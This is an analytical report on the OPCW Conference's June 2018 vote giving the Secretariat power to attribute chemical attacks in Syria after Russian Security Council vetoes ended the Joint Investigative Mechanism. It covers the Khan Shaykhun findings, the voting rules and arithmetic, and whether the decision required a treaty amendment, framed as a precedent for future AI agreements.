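# The 2018 OPCW vote on attributing chemical attacks, and whether a treaty majority could overrule a great power on AI thresholds

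## The chemical weapons ban and the vetoes that ended the first inquiry

On 27 June 2018, in The Hague, the member states of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted 82 to 24 to let the treaty's staff identify who had carried out chemical attacks in Syria. Russia and China opposed the decision, and Russia had already used its UN Security Council veto to end an earlier inquiry with the same task. Members of a future AI agreement could face the same problem if they had to establish that an AI system had reached a dangerous capability and a great power did not want them to.

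### The treaty and its organs

The Chemical Weapons Convention (the Convention), in force since 1997, forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons "under any circumstances". That phrase matters for Syria because an older treaty, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, bans use only in war between states, as Talmon and Yadav (2021) point out in *Germany works to strengthen the international response*. Syria had accepted the Protocol in 1968, but it did not cover the civil war. Besides purpose-made war gases, the Convention covers everyday industrial chemicals such as chlorine when they are used as weapons.

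The Convention binds the 193 states that have joined it, called States Parties. Anthony (2020) stresses in *Strengthening Global Regimes* that the obligations fall on all of them equally, with no special status for any state or group. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries out the treaty. Every State Party has one vote in the OPCW's plenary body, the Conference. An elected Executive Council of 41 states deals with compliance between the Conference's sessions. The inspectors and other permanent staff make up the Secretariat, which is led by a Director-General.

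Hart (2018) explains in *Confrontation at the OPCW* that inspectors mostly check whether a state's declaration of its chemicals and plants is consistent, and do not look for violations as such. The treaty's negotiators insisted that the OPCW was not a coercive body. They expected the UN Security Council to be mainly responsible for correcting fundamental violations.

The Convention contains stronger tools. A State Party can demand a challenge inspection of another, or ask the Director-General to investigate an alleged attack. The Conference can suspend a violator's rights, recommend collective measures, and take a grave case to the UN. But when Becker-Jakob reviewed the record in *Countering the Use of Chemical Weapons in Syria* (2019), states had used none of these provisions over Syria and had improvised new bodies instead.

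### What happened, and who did it

Syria joined the Convention under threat of military attack. On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin struck the Ghouta area of Damascus. Counts of the victims range from just over 300 to around 1,500. The United States and France prepared to attack Syria, but Russia then brokered a deal under which Syria accepted the Convention and gave up the stockpile it declared. The Convention took effect for Syria on 14 October 2013. The Security Council backed the deal with resolution 2118, which barred Syria from using or keeping chemical weapons. The Council also decided to answer violations with measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers sanctions and force.

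Reports of attacks kept coming, now with chlorine. In April 2014 the OPCW's Director-General set up the Fact-Finding Mission to establish whether anyone had used chemical weapons in Syria. By early 2019 it had looked into more than 80 allegations and had found that use was confirmed or highly likely in 41. It had no mandate to say who was responsible.

The two questions differ partly in the evidence they need. Soil samples and patients' symptoms can show that sarin reached people in a particular street, but not who sent it. To attribute an attack, which means identifying who carried it out, an investigator has to know which side held the ground a shell came from, whose aircraft were overhead, or whether the poison matches a known stockpile. In the case of Ltamenah, a town hit on 30 March 2017, the Fact-Finding Mission had sarin in samples, casualties with the right symptoms and fragments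 of a suitable munition. It concluded that someone had "more than likely" used sarin, and had to stop there. On the chlorine attacks of 2014, it had gone no further than establishing that helicopters took part.

The distinction between establishing that chemical weapons were used and establishing who used them is also political. Every government on the Security Council could condemn the use of chemical weapons in Syria without accusing anyone in particular. Identifying who was responsible could expose a government to sanctions under resolution 2118.

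### An inquiry that needed Russia's consent

The Security Council has ten elected members and five permanent ones (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). A substantive resolution needs nine votes in favour and no vote against from a permanent member. Such a vote against is called a veto, and UN News' *Security Council fails at fresh attempt to renew panel investigating chemical weapons* explains that it prevents the Council from adopting the text. A permanent member that dislikes a resolution but does not want to block it can abstain. Procedural motions, such as a proposal to adjourn, cannot be vetoed.

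In August 2015 the Security Council voted unanimously for resolution 2235, which set up the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify "to the greatest extent feasible" the individuals, groups or governments behind chemical attacks in Syria. Russia spoke in favour. Its ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, told the Council that the question of who had used the weapons remained open and that the new body would help answer it, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Resolution 2235 (2015), Establishing Mechanism to Identify Perpetrators* (2015). China said that investigators must respect Syria's sovereignty. Syria's representative denied that the government had ever used such weapons and blamed armed groups.

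The Mechanism could investigate only cases in which the Fact-Finding Mission had already found that chemical weapons had been used or likely used, but its formal powers in those cases were broad. Syria and all other parties in the country had to give it full access to any place, person or material it considered relevant, provided it had reasonable grounds, even in areas outside the government's control. It could also gather evidence that the Fact-Finding Mission had never seen.

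The Mechanism could make demands but had no power to enforce them. Edmond Mulet, who headed it in 2017, told the Council that it had no judicial powers, could not force anyone to hand over documents, and depended on voluntary cooperation. Its greater weakness was that the Council had created it for only one year, so it needed Russia's consent again each time its mandate ran out. The first renewal, in November 2016, came after a damaging delay. Uruguay's representative later recalled that six months had passed before the Mechanism was working again, and that many experienced staff had left.

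### What the Mechanism found

The Mechanism examined eleven cases and assigned responsibility in six. By Becker-Jakob's tally, it held the Syrian armed forces responsible for three chlorine attacks and one sarin attack, and the Islamic State for two attacks with sulphur mustard, a blistering agent. *Chemical and biological security threats*, from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, lists chlorine attacks at Talmenes on 21 April 2014 and at Qmenas and Sarmin on 16 March 2015, mustard attacks at Marea in August 2015 and Umm Hawsh in September 2016, and a sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun on 4 April 2017. The evidence in the other five cases was inconclusive.

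After the Mechanism's reports of 2016, 42 states sponsored a draft resolution to condemn the Syrian forces and the Islamic State and to impose sanctions on those responsible. Russia and China vetoed it on 28 February 2017. This first veto blocked those measures but did not end the inquiry.

A sarin attack on the opposition-held town of Khan Shaykhun changed that. It killed about 100 people, and some 200 more survived acute exposure. Three days later the United States fired cruise missiles at Shayrat, the airbase it believed the attack had come from. On 12 April Russia vetoed a Western draft that would have condemned the attack and set out Syria's obligations to the investigators. The Fact-Finding Mission confirmed in June that the substance was sarin, and the case passed to the Mechanism.

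Mulet described the work to the Council on 7 November 2017 (UN Security Council, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2017, verbatim record). His team had interviewed more than 30 witnesses beyond those the Fact-Finding Mission had heard, and had reviewed 2,247 photographs, 1,284 video files and 639 documents. They tested eight explanations of the attack, including that someone had staged it to incriminate the government.

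Several pieces of evidence pointed to Syria. Information from the Syrian government itself confirmed that Syrian military aircraft were close to the town between 6.30 and 7 in the morning. Two people filmed explosions across the town between 6.42 and 6.52, and forensic institutes judged the footage genuine. Satellite images showed that the crater from which the sarin had spread was formed that same day. Laboratories compared sarin from the site with samples that the OPCW had taken from Syria's stockpile in 2014, and found a match in DF, a chemical needed to make sarin.

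Mulet acknowledged that the Mechanism could not establish with certainty whether the aircraft had taken off from Shayrat or what type it was. Experts also could not rule out that something other than an aerial bomb had made the crater. The Mechanism nevertheless reported on 26 October 2017 that Syria was responsible.

### Four votes in twenty-five days

The mandate was due to expire on 17 November. The United States had announced in August that it wanted an early renewal, and it put its draft to a vote two days before the Khan Shaykhun report came out.

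| Date (2017) | Draft | Sponsor | For | Against | Abstaining | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October | Renewal for one year | United States | 11 | 2 | 2 | Russian veto |
| 16 November | Renewal for one year, with provisions on standards of evidence | United States and six others | 11 | 2 | 2 | Russian veto |
| 16 November | Renewal for one year, with new work at Khan Shaykhun and Shayrat | Russia and China, then Bolivia | 4 | 7 | 4 | Too few votes |
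| 17 November | Renewal for 30 days | Japan | 12 | 2 | 1 | Russian veto |

Bolivia voted with Russia every time. China never joined in the vetoes; it abstained on the three drafts that Russia blocked.

Russia's reason in October was that the Council should read and discuss the report before extending the mandate. Its new ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, proposed adjourning until 7 November, but lost that procedural vote by 4 to 8, with 3 abstentions. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism*, he accused Washington of staging the vote to embarrass Russia, and promised that Russia would accept clear and incontrovertible evidence of guilt. The British ambassador replied that making the mandate depend on a report's content itself politicised the inquiry. American diplomats argued that a gap in the mandate would scatter the staff again.

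Russia had a reasonable objection to the timing of the vote. Three weeks of the mandate remained, and Bolivia fairly asked why anyone would call a vote knowing that a veto would follow. The veto was Russia's ninth on Syria, according to Security Council Report's *November 2017 Monthly Forecast* (2017). But Russia's vetoes continued after the report was published, when the objection no longer applied.

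By 16 November Russia was objecting to the Mechanism's methods. Nebenzia told the Council that the American text would entrench the Mechanism's flaws. The Russian-Chinese alternative called for investigators to go to Khan Shaykhun and Shayrat, for more attention to chemical weapons in the hands of armed groups, and for praise of Syria's "full and profound cooperation". The Americans had made some concessions. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt 2 Resolutions on Investigative Mechanism in Syria* (2017) summarises their revised draft, which called for high methodological standards and encouraged the Mechanism to tell the Council whenever it could not reach a site. The two governments also disagreed about whether they had negotiated. Nebenzia counted three meetings with the Americans, while the US ambassador, Nikki Haley, complained that Russia had held no consultations on its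 own text.

Japan's draft would have kept the Mechanism running for 30 days while the UN Secretary-General drew up proposals on its structure and methods that reflected the members' views. Haley pointed out that Russia's draft from the day before contained almost the same request. Egypt, which had abstained on the American draft, and Kazakhstan, which had voted for both of the previous day's drafts, supported Japan's.

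In the UN Security Council's verbatim record of 17 November, *The situation in the Middle East* (2017), Nebenzia argued in reply that the Secretary-General could not reconcile diametrically opposed views, and that no extension was possible until the Council had fixed the Mechanism's basic faults. He called the Khan Shaykhun investigation fictitious and its leaders disgraced. He also blamed the other side for the closure, arguing that three permanent members had in effect vetoed the Russian draft by voting against it. But the draft received only four of the nine votes it needed, so it would have failed even if all three had abstained.

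The mandate ended that night. France's ambassador counted three Russian vetoes on the Mechanism, five on chemical weapons in Syria that year, and eleven on Syria in all.

### Were the criticisms sound?

Russia stated its objections most fully in a four-page document on the Khan Shaykhun report. Nebenzia (2017) sent it to the Secretary-General in *Letter dated 31 October 2017 from the Permanent Representative*. Much of the document concerns steps the investigators had not taken.

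The investigators had not gone to Khan Shaykhun. Nebenzia maintained that security guarantees had been available. Mulet acknowledged that a visit might have been useful but judged it too dangerous. The Nusrah Front, which the UN lists as a terrorist group, held the town, and the UN's security department warned of shelling, repeated air strikes and risks that no deal with the armed groups would remove.

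The investigators had visited the Shayrat airbase in October but taken no samples. Mulet explained that the base covers about ten square kilometres and that a single chemical bomb would have left too little trace to find without knowing where to look. Russia replied that the places to look were known, because Syria had declared its chemical storage site at the base years before and OPCW inspectors had examined it. This is a reasonable point, but clean samples from a former storage site would not have shown that the aircraft that flew on the morning of the attack carried no chemical weapons.

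Unidentified people had handled the physical evidence from the crater. The investigators accepted that this lowered its value, but Nebenzia objected that they still treated a filler cap with traces of sarin as typical of Syrian bombs. He suggested that somebody could have brought the metal from another part of the country. This is probably the strongest Russian objection, but it applies to only part of the evidence. The timing of the flights, the authenticated videos and the satellite images did not depend on who had picked up the fragments, and both the Syrian government and non-governmental groups had supplied sarin samples.

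Nebenzia explained the chemical match by writing that Syria had described its recipe in its 2013 declaration, so any hostile state could have copied it. That is possible, but his letter contains no evidence that anyone did.

Hospital records also showed 247 admissions with symptoms of sarin poisoning, 57 of them timed before the attack, including some at a hospital 125 kilometres away. The Mechanism attributed this to poor record-keeping in the chaos. Nebenzia thought one case in four was too many for clerical error and took it as a sign that the event was staged. Mulet acknowledged irregularities but did not think they changed the result, and he stressed that his team had found no proof of staging. One argument against staging was that no witnesses had seen anyone plant a device. Nebenzia mocked this argument by asking who would do such a thing in front of witnesses.

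Other countries were uneasy too. Egypt and China wanted visits to the sites, and Ethiopia doubted some of the report's conclusions, but all three wanted the Mechanism to continue, and Egypt and Ethiopia voted for Japan's proposal to extend it. Russia seems to have objected to more than the inquiry's methods. According to Becker-Jakob, the replacement it favoured would have given the Council a more active role in choosing the investigators and, after the investigation, in determining who was guilty. Russia could then have used its veto to block the verdict without ending the inquiry.

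### Ways round the veto

Governments already had some ways around the Council's veto. The oldest is the UN Secretary-General's mechanism for investigating alleged chemical and biological attacks, which a government can trigger by request. Syria, France and Britain made requests in 2013, when Syria had not yet joined the Convention and the OPCW had no authority there. The Secretary-General's team investigated seven allegations and found chemical weapons use confirmed or highly likely in four, including Ghouta. Its mandate was to establish whether chemical weapons had been used, an easier question than who had used them, and it did not name a perpetrator.

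The General Assembly, where every UN member has one vote and none has a veto, went further on 21 December 2016. It voted 105 to 15, with 52 abstentions, to adopt resolution 71/248, which created a body to collect and preserve evidence of the most serious crimes in Syria and prepare case files for prosecutors. Diplomats call it the International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism. Assembly resolutions do not bind states, and some governments do not accept the body as legitimate. It also depends on courts to use its files, and the International Criminal Court could not take the case because Syria had not joined it and Russia had vetoed a Security Council referral. The files would have to wait until another national or international court could use them.

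The UN Human Rights Council's commission of inquiry on Syria listed 37 chemical attacks from 2012 to 2018 and attributed 32 of them to the Syrian government. But chemical weapons were one of many kinds of abuse it covered, and of the bodies investigating these attacks, only the OPCW carried out its own environmental and biomedical analyses. Hart judged that the Joint Investigative Mechanism had been the only multilateral arms control body with both the chemical expertise and the mandate to attribute attacks.

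In January 2018, two months after the Mechanism closed, France launched the International Partnership against Impunity for the Use of Chemical Weapons, a group of like-minded governments. The partnership relied on publicity, using a website to name people and institutions involved in chemical attacks. On the day of the launch, France also imposed sanctions on individuals and companies with links to Syria's chemical programme. The partnership could publicise accusations but had no inspectors to establish them, and a government it accused could dismiss it as a group of opponents.

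### Salisbury and Douma

Two attacks within five weeks then made this gap harder to accept. On 4 March 2018, a nerve agent from the Soviet-developed novichok family poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. An OPCW team sent at Britain's request confirmed the British identification of the poison but did not address where it had come from or who had used it, because those questions were outside its mandate.

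On 7 April, reports emerged of a chemical attack on Douma, near Damascus, that killed between 40 and 70 people. Three days later, the Security Council again failed to agree on an investigative body that could attribute responsibility for chemical attacks. The United States, Britain and France relied on their own assessments and bombed sites that they linked to Syria's chemical programme before the Fact-Finding Mission had begun work on the ground. Russia and Syria maintained that opposition groups and rescue workers had staged the event. The Mission reached Douma two weeks after the attack. In March 2019, it reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon, but it still could not say who.

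By then Britain and its partners had stopped waiting for the UN Security Council to act. On 29 May 2018 eleven states asked the OPCW's Director-General to convene, as soon as possible, a special session of the Conference, where Russia would have one vote out of 193. In *Chemical Weapons Convention*, Johnson (2018), the British foreign secretary, justified the request to Parliament by saying that chemical weapons had been used in Syria, Iraq, Malaysia and now Britain, and that Russian vetoes had left nobody to assign responsibility for the attacks in Syria.

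## How the vote of June 2018 was called and counted

The eleven governments behind the letter of 29 May were those of Britain, the United States, Canada, France, Germany, Poland, Bulgaria, Romania, Japan, Australia and New Zealand. Under Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member may request a special session of the Conference, but one third of the members must support the request, so the letter alone could not force a meeting. Once a third support it, the Director-General must convene the session within 30 days, unless the request specifies otherwise, and no government can stop it.

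### Getting the session

The Convention had 192 States Parties at the time, so Britain and its partners needed the support of 64. Two days after the letter, Britain's national security adviser, Mark Sedwill, went to The Hague to win over ambassadors, the Associated Press (2018) reported. The request had enough support by the time the Executive Council met on 4 June, according to the OPCW (2018). The UK government's *Foreign Secretary calls for international action on chemical weapons* mentions more than 80 supporting countries, while Earl Howe, the defence minister who spoke for Britain at the session, later counted 90. Johnson told Parliament that no State Party had obtained a special session in this way since 2002.

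China, Iran, Russia, Syria and Venezuela opposed holding the session. McLeish, in *Chemical weapons*, quotes their joint statement to the Council, in which they doubted that the requesting states really cared about their own commitments under the Convention. The five also argued, in the text that the OPCW circulated, that the annual session and a five-yearly review conference were already in preparation, and that a special session needed "a meaningful and highly important reason" as well as the support of a third of the members, though Article VIII does not require such a reason. Anthony reports that some other governments would have preferred to wait for the November meetings, which offered more time to study proposals and build agreement. The requesting states answered that the Convention faced an "unprecedented threat".

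The Council drew up an agenda with one substantive item, "Upholding the global ban against chemical weapons use". Ambassador Abdelouahab Bellouki of Morocco opened the session on the morning of 26 June. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018), 152 States Parties took part. The Convention had 193 parties, including Palestine, which had just joined, so 41 did not take part.

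Opponents forced a vote on the agenda, which is normally a formality. The OPCW's *Provisional Agenda of the Fourth Special Session* (2018) had noted that questions of procedure, such as this one, would be decided by a simple majority. The Conference approved the agenda by 98 votes to 9, with China, Cuba, Iran, Laos, Myanmar, Nicaragua, Russia, Syria and Venezuela voting against. This vote was about whether to hold the discussion, and it overstated support for Britain's proposal. Belarus, Botswana, Kazakhstan, Uganda and Uzbekistan all voted for the agenda and then, a day later, against the British text.

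### What the text ordered

Britain submitted a revised draft on 22 June, four days before the session, with 30 co-sponsors, most of them European. The others included Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand and the United States, but no country from Africa, Latin America or the Arab world. The Conference adopted the text as decision C-SS-4/DEC.3, which diplomats call the June decision. The OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018) gives it in full. In most of its 25 operative paragraphs, the Conference condemns, welcomes, recalls or encourages. The most important paragraphs are 10, 12, 19 and 20.

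Paragraph 10 gave the Secretariat a new duty to "put in place arrangements to identify the perpetrators" of chemical attacks in Syria, by identifying and reporting all information that might bear on the origin of the weapons. It must report regularly to the Executive Council and to the UN Secretary-General. The Secretariat set up the Investigation and Identification Team to do this work.

Paragraph 10 applies only to cases in Syria where the Fact-Finding Mission has found that someone used or likely used chemical weapons and the Joint Investigative Mechanism has not already reported. The new investigators would therefore not reopen Khan Shaykhun. They could take up the attacks at Ltamenah in March 2017 and Saraqib in February 2018, which another paragraph lists as still lacking an identified perpetrator, and any later attack that the Mission confirmed. Paragraph 10 gives the Secretariat no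 new right to enter places or demand documents, although the Security Council had ordered Syria to give the Mechanism such access.

Paragraph 10 has no end date, which made its mandate much more secure than the Mechanism's, which had needed regular renewal. To cancel the new mandate, opponents would need another decision of the Conference, either by consensus or by the same two-thirds majority that supporters had needed in June 2018. However, members still had to approve the money for the work in each budget.

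Paragraph 12 requires the Secretariat to preserve its information and give it to the evidence-gathering body that the UN General Assembly created in resolution 71/248, and to other relevant UN investigations. The OPCW cannot try anyone, but its material could reach prosecutors this way.

Paragraph 19 affirms that whenever someone uses chemical weapons on the territory of a State Party, those responsible "should be identified". It also stresses the value of an independent investigation by the Secretariat, but does not instruct the Secretariat to carry one out.

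Paragraph 20 extends attribution beyond Syria, but only when a State Party investigating a possible chemical attack on its own territory asks for help. The Director-General can then provide experts to identify the perpetrators, and may recruit them from outside. Britain could have used such help after Salisbury, but a government that had gassed its own population would be unlikely to ask for it. Syria was the only case in which the Conference ordered attribution whether or not the government agreed. In the same paragraph, the Conference also invited the Director-General to bring detailed proposals to its next regular session.

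In the decision, the Conference also condemned the attacks that the Mechanism had attributed to Syria, including the one at Khan Shaykhun. It concluded that Syria must have failed to declare and destroy all its weapons, and demanded that Syria declare the rest, but imposed no penalty. States that voted for the decision were therefore also accepting findings that Russia had spent the previous autumn disputing.

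### Twenty-four hours to find consensus

Under Article VIII(18), the Conference should decide matters of substance by consensus as far as possible. If members cannot agree when an issue comes up for decision, the chair must defer the vote for 24 hours, make "every effort" during that time to bring about consensus, and report to the Conference before the period ends. If there is still no consensus, the Conference decides by a two-thirds majority of members present and voting. If members disagree over whether a question is one of substance, it is treated as one unless two-thirds decide otherwise, so a bare majority cannot avoid the two-thirds requirement by declaring that a question is not one of substance.

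The delay gives opponents a day to negotiate or find more votes, but it does not let them prevent the vote, because the rule does not provide for a second deferral.

On the first day, Britain's Howe asked the chair to find out immediately whether members could adopt the British text by consensus and, if not, to schedule a vote "in exactly 24 hours" (Arab News, *UK moves to bolster powers of chemical weapons body*, 2018). Russia, Iran and Syria objected at once and accused Britain of breaking the rules, but the chair ruled that the request was in order.

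It is unclear whether anyone then sought consensus. The lawyer Orakhelashvili (2020), in *The Attribution Decision Adopted by the OPCW's Conference of States Parties*, found no evidence in the session's documents that members had tried. When he asked the OPCW, its public affairs office replied only that the States Parties had followed all rules and procedures. The official report of the session does not mention a deferral, talks led by the chair, or a report back from him. The second day, when the vote took place, was closed to the public.

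Howe's request suggests that Britain regarded the 24 hours mainly as a waiting period. That may satisfy the rule's wording, which makes the chair, not the sponsors, responsible for seeking agreement. A day of talks also seems unlikely to have achieved much. Russia's delegation held that attribution went beyond the OPCW's mandate and that a special session could not create a body to do it, and no change of wording could have reconciled that with paragraph 10. The complaint is stronger coming from governments that accepted attribution in principle and wanted time to work on the terms.

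### Five amendments and a rival draft

Five governments proposed amendments to the British draft. For each amendment, two delegations spoke in favour, Britain and France spoke against, and the Conference voted.

| Amendment proposed by | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | 22 | 76 |
| Belarus | 23 | 78 |
| Venezuela | 21 | 78 |
| Iran | 19 | 79 |
| Burundi | 23 | 78 |

The lists of votes by country in the official report show that the membership of the two sides changed from vote to vote. India voted with Britain against all five amendments and then voted against the decision. Uruguay also opposed all five and then abstained. Cuba supported all five, but its name does not appear on either side of the final vote. Burundi voted against Kazakhstan's amendment and for the other four. The votes on the amendments therefore did not reveal the size of the final opposition, since some governments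 disliked both the British text and the attempts to change it.

Russia and China had also proposed a complete alternative, a draft decision on making the OPCW better able to counter the threat of chemical attacks. They withdrew it in favour of a draft from Burundi, "Standing up to Protect and Uphold the CWC", which became the main rival to the British text and had the support of Belarus, Iran, Kazakhstan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan and Venezuela. Members voted on the British draft first, and after it passed, Burundi withdrew its own without a vote.

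The Conference adopted the British draft by 82 votes to 24. The chair closed the session at 21:07 on 27 June, a day earlier than planned.

### The arithmetic

*Sanctioning Syria*, an analysis on The Trench, a blog about chemical and biological weapons, explains how the Conference counts members "present and voting". Officials call the roll, and each delegate in the room answers "yes", "no" or "abstention". Only "yes" and "no" votes count towards the total, so abstaining has the same effect on the result as being absent. Members that owe two full years of contributions normally lose their vote.

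Two-thirds of the votes cast, not counting abstentions, must be in favour, so a proposal needs at least twice as many votes for it as against it.

Britain's proposal received 82 votes in favour and 24 against. It needed two-thirds of the yes and no votes, so with 82 in favour it would still have passed with as many as 41 against. To block it, the opponents needed 18 more votes, which they could have found among the states that abstained or stayed away, without converting any supporters.

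Converting supporters would have taken fewer states, because each switch from yes to no removes a vote from one side and adds one to the other. After eleven switches the count would have been 71 to 35, still just enough to pass. A twelfth would have made it 70 to 36, or 66.0% in favor, and defeated the decision. If Russia had only persuaded supporters to abstain, it would have needed 35 of them.

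The official report does not record abstentions, and the published counts differ. McLeish gives 26. The Trench gives 27, but that includes Bahrain, which the official report lists as voting in favour. Without Bahrain, its count is also 26. Howe's figure was 15, according to BASIC's *Attributing Chemical Weapons Use*, an account of a meeting in the British Parliament. McLeish's figure fits the other evidence best. The discrepancy did not affect the result in The Hague, but it would matter under a rule that counted abstentions, such as the one in the second row below.

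| Rule | Votes needed | Share in favour | Result with 82 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of votes for and against (the actual rule) | 71 of 106 | 77.4% | Adopted |
| Two-thirds, with 26 abstentions counted | 88 of 132 | 62.1% | Rejected |
| More than half of all members | 97 of 193 | 42.5% | Rejected |
| Two-thirds of all members | 129 of 193 | 42.5% | Rejected |

Britain would have had almost no chance under the last of these rules, which required two-thirds of the whole membership. It would have needed 129 votes from the 152 states that took part, and it would have had only 108 even if every abstainer had voted yes. With so many governments absent from The Hague, the rule would have come close to requiring consensus.

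Article VIII applies a stricter rule to the Executive Council, which needs the votes of two-thirds of all its 41 members, or 28, to decide matters of substance. An abstention or absence therefore has the same effect as a vote against, and any 14 members can block a decision by not supporting it. In October 2018 a draft budget won 27 votes in the Council, with 5 against and 8 abstentions, and failed by one vote. Under the Conference's rule, which excludes abstentions, the budget would have passed with 27 of 32 votes, or 84%.

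The difference made the Conference the easier place to win a contested vote. It was also the natural place to decide this question, since the Convention makes it the OPCW's principal organ and lets it consider the powers of both the Council and the Secretariat. No state has a veto in either the Conference or the Council, and Russia's vote in the Conference was one of 24 against.

The 24 opponents could not have blocked the vote by walking out on their own. The Conference needs a quorum of 97, a majority of its members, and the 82 supporters and 26 abstainers made 108. To break the quorum, at least twelve abstainers would have had to leave too, with no other delegations in the room.

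In a statement on the day of the vote, the Russian Foreign Ministry (2018) compared support with the whole membership, setting the 82 countries that backed the British draft against "the remaining 111". Of those 111, 24 voted against, 26 abstained and 61 did not vote. Counted the same way, 169 members did not oppose the decision. Fewer than half of the members had endorsed a major change in what the OPCW does, but that does not mean that 111 states rejected it. The voting rule that Russia accepted when it joined does not count members that abstain or do not vote.

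### Who voted how

All 28 countries then in the European Union voted in favour, as did the United States, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Turkey, Saudi Arabia, Mexico and Nigeria. Russia, China, India, Iran, South Africa, the Philippines and Viet Nam voted against. Brazil, Argentina and Pakistan abstained. Support was uneven across regions, according to figures from The Trench, which combine abstainers and absentees.

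| Regional group | Members | For | Against | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 52 | 9 | 7 | 36 |
| Asia | 56 | 17 | 12 | 27 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 18 | 2 | 3 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 10 | 3 | 20 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 28 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 193 | 82 | 24 | 87 |

More governments voted for the decision than against it in every region, which counts against Russia and Syria's description of it as a purely Western project. But the two-thirds majority depended on the Western and Eastern European groups, which together voted 46 to 2 in favour. The other three groups voted 36 to 22 in favour, or 62%, which would have fallen short of two-thirds.

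Africa had the most members that voted neither for nor against: 36 of 52, most of them absent. If half of those 36 had voted no, the decision would have failed. The rule favours governments that can afford permanent missions in The Hague and can fill a seat there at four weeks' notice.

The decision condemned chemical attacks in Iraq, Malaysia, Syria and the United Kingdom. Of those four countries, only the United Kingdom voted for it. Syria voted against it, and Iraq and Malaysia took part in the session but did not vote for or against it.

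### Pressure, and the reasons governments gave

Both sides lobbied hard for votes and described each other's efforts in harsh terms. The Russian Foreign Ministry alleged "direct bribery of a number of delegations and blatant blackmail". Syria's ambassador told the Conference that the sponsors had won through threats and intimidation, and had put members under unprecedented pressure (Al-Sabbagh, 2018, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Bassam Al-Sabbagh*). Neither offered any evidence or named a delegation that had been bribed or threatened. Governments certainly lobbied, as Sedwill's visit shows, but the accusations of bribery and threats rest on the word of the two states with most reason to discredit the result.

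The British account is flattering to Britain. BASIC reports that Howe called Russia's conduct at the session a "masterclass" in filibustering, meaning the use of procedure to delay a vote. Angus Lapsley, a director at the Foreign Office, credited the success to strong support from allies, flexible diplomacy and the decision to seek attribution powers for Syria in particular. The last reason is plausible, because a government could vote for paragraph 10 without exposing itself to the same treatment. Outside Syria, paragraph 20 left the initiative with the country where the attack took place. Richard Guthrie, a chemical weapons expert at the same meeting, praised the initiative but wondered whether its outcome was merely the "least worst" solution.

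Of the governments that voted against but did not dispute the need to hold perpetrators to account, India gave the most detailed reasons. Rajamony (2018), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Venu Rajamony*, complained that the sponsors had not finished consulting. His main objection was to paragraphs 10 and 20, which he thought would give the Director-General "unprecedented and unchecked powers" and make the investigator a judge as well. He also thought they effectively amended the Convention. India remained willing to discuss attribution within the existing framework.

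Paragraph 10 obliges the Secretariat to report to the Council and leaves any response to governments, so "unchecked" is too strong. But Rajamony had a point about the balance between the OPCW's organs, because the decision let the Secretariat name a perpetrator without first asking the Council to approve the finding. This was an advantage for the sponsors, since 14 members could have blocked a finding in a Council vote.

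The abstainers mostly objected to the speed and to the loss of consensus. Bangladesh said in the OPCW's *Statement by the Delegation of the People's Republic of Bangladesh* (2018) that it was torn over what to do in so short a time. Guatemala's delegation recalled in the OPCW's *Intervención de la República de Guatemala* (2018) that it had supported the request for the session, but The Trench lists the country as abstaining.

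Ecuador also abstained, according to The Trench, although it wanted the OPCW to be able to identify perpetrators. *Statement by Ambassador Fernando Bucheli* (2018) argued that members should settle the matter by consensus at the November conferences, with clear definitions and attention to the cost, to give the mandate as much legitimacy as possible. Morocco voted for the British draft but, according to *Statement by Mr Abdelkader Abidine* (2018), still wanted members to redouble their efforts to agree on a mechanism by consensus.

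Uruguay's abstention is the most revealing, because the year before, Uruguay had co-sponsored a draft to renew the Joint Investigative Mechanism. In a statement circulated by the OPCW (2018), its delegation still regretted the failure of that draft and called attribution fundamental to punishing and deterring attacks. But it saw no need for a new body when governments could stop blocking the existing ones. It wanted the OPCW to remain a technical organisation with a culture of consensus, and asked the states directly involved to keep looking for a solution through the UN. Russia, however, could still veto any such solution in the Security Council.

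## Whether the treaty allowed the decision

After losing the vote, Russia argued that giving the OPCW the task of attribution changed the Convention itself, which members can do only by amendment. A single State Party can defeat an amendment by voting against it. If Russia was right, it could have blocked the change alone, and the 82 votes for Britain's proposal had no legal effect.

### Decision or amendment

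Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention sets out how members amend the treaty. Any member may propose an amendment, which the Director-General circulates. If at least a third of the members say within 30 days that they want to consider it further, the members hold an Amendment Conference, no sooner than 60 days after the circulation. To adopt the amendment, more than half of all members must vote for it and none may vote against it. Every state that voted in favour must then ratify the amendment, after which it binds all members, including those that abstained or stayed away.

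The British proposal could not have met these conditions. It received 82 votes, 15 short of a majority of the 193 members, and any one of its 24 opponents could have blocked it. Even an amendment without opponents can wait for years, because a slow parliament in one supporting country delays it for every member.

Article XV also contains an easier procedure for changing the Convention's annexes on "matters of an administrative or technical nature". A change recommended by the Executive Council is approved unless a member objects within 90 days. If a member does object, the Conference decides by its usual two-thirds majority whether the change is administrative or technical and whether to adopt it. Changes to the treaty's list of controlled chemicals always follow this procedure. Anthony reports that the Conference first amended that list in November 2019, when it added the novichoks.

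Article XV excludes some parts of the annexes from the easier procedure, including the rules on challenge inspections, but not the part on alleged use of chemical weapons. Supporters could therefore have tried to add attribution to that part by a two-thirds vote. But they would have had to present a bitterly disputed new task as a technical matter, and the procedure's successive deadlines could have added up to more than a year.

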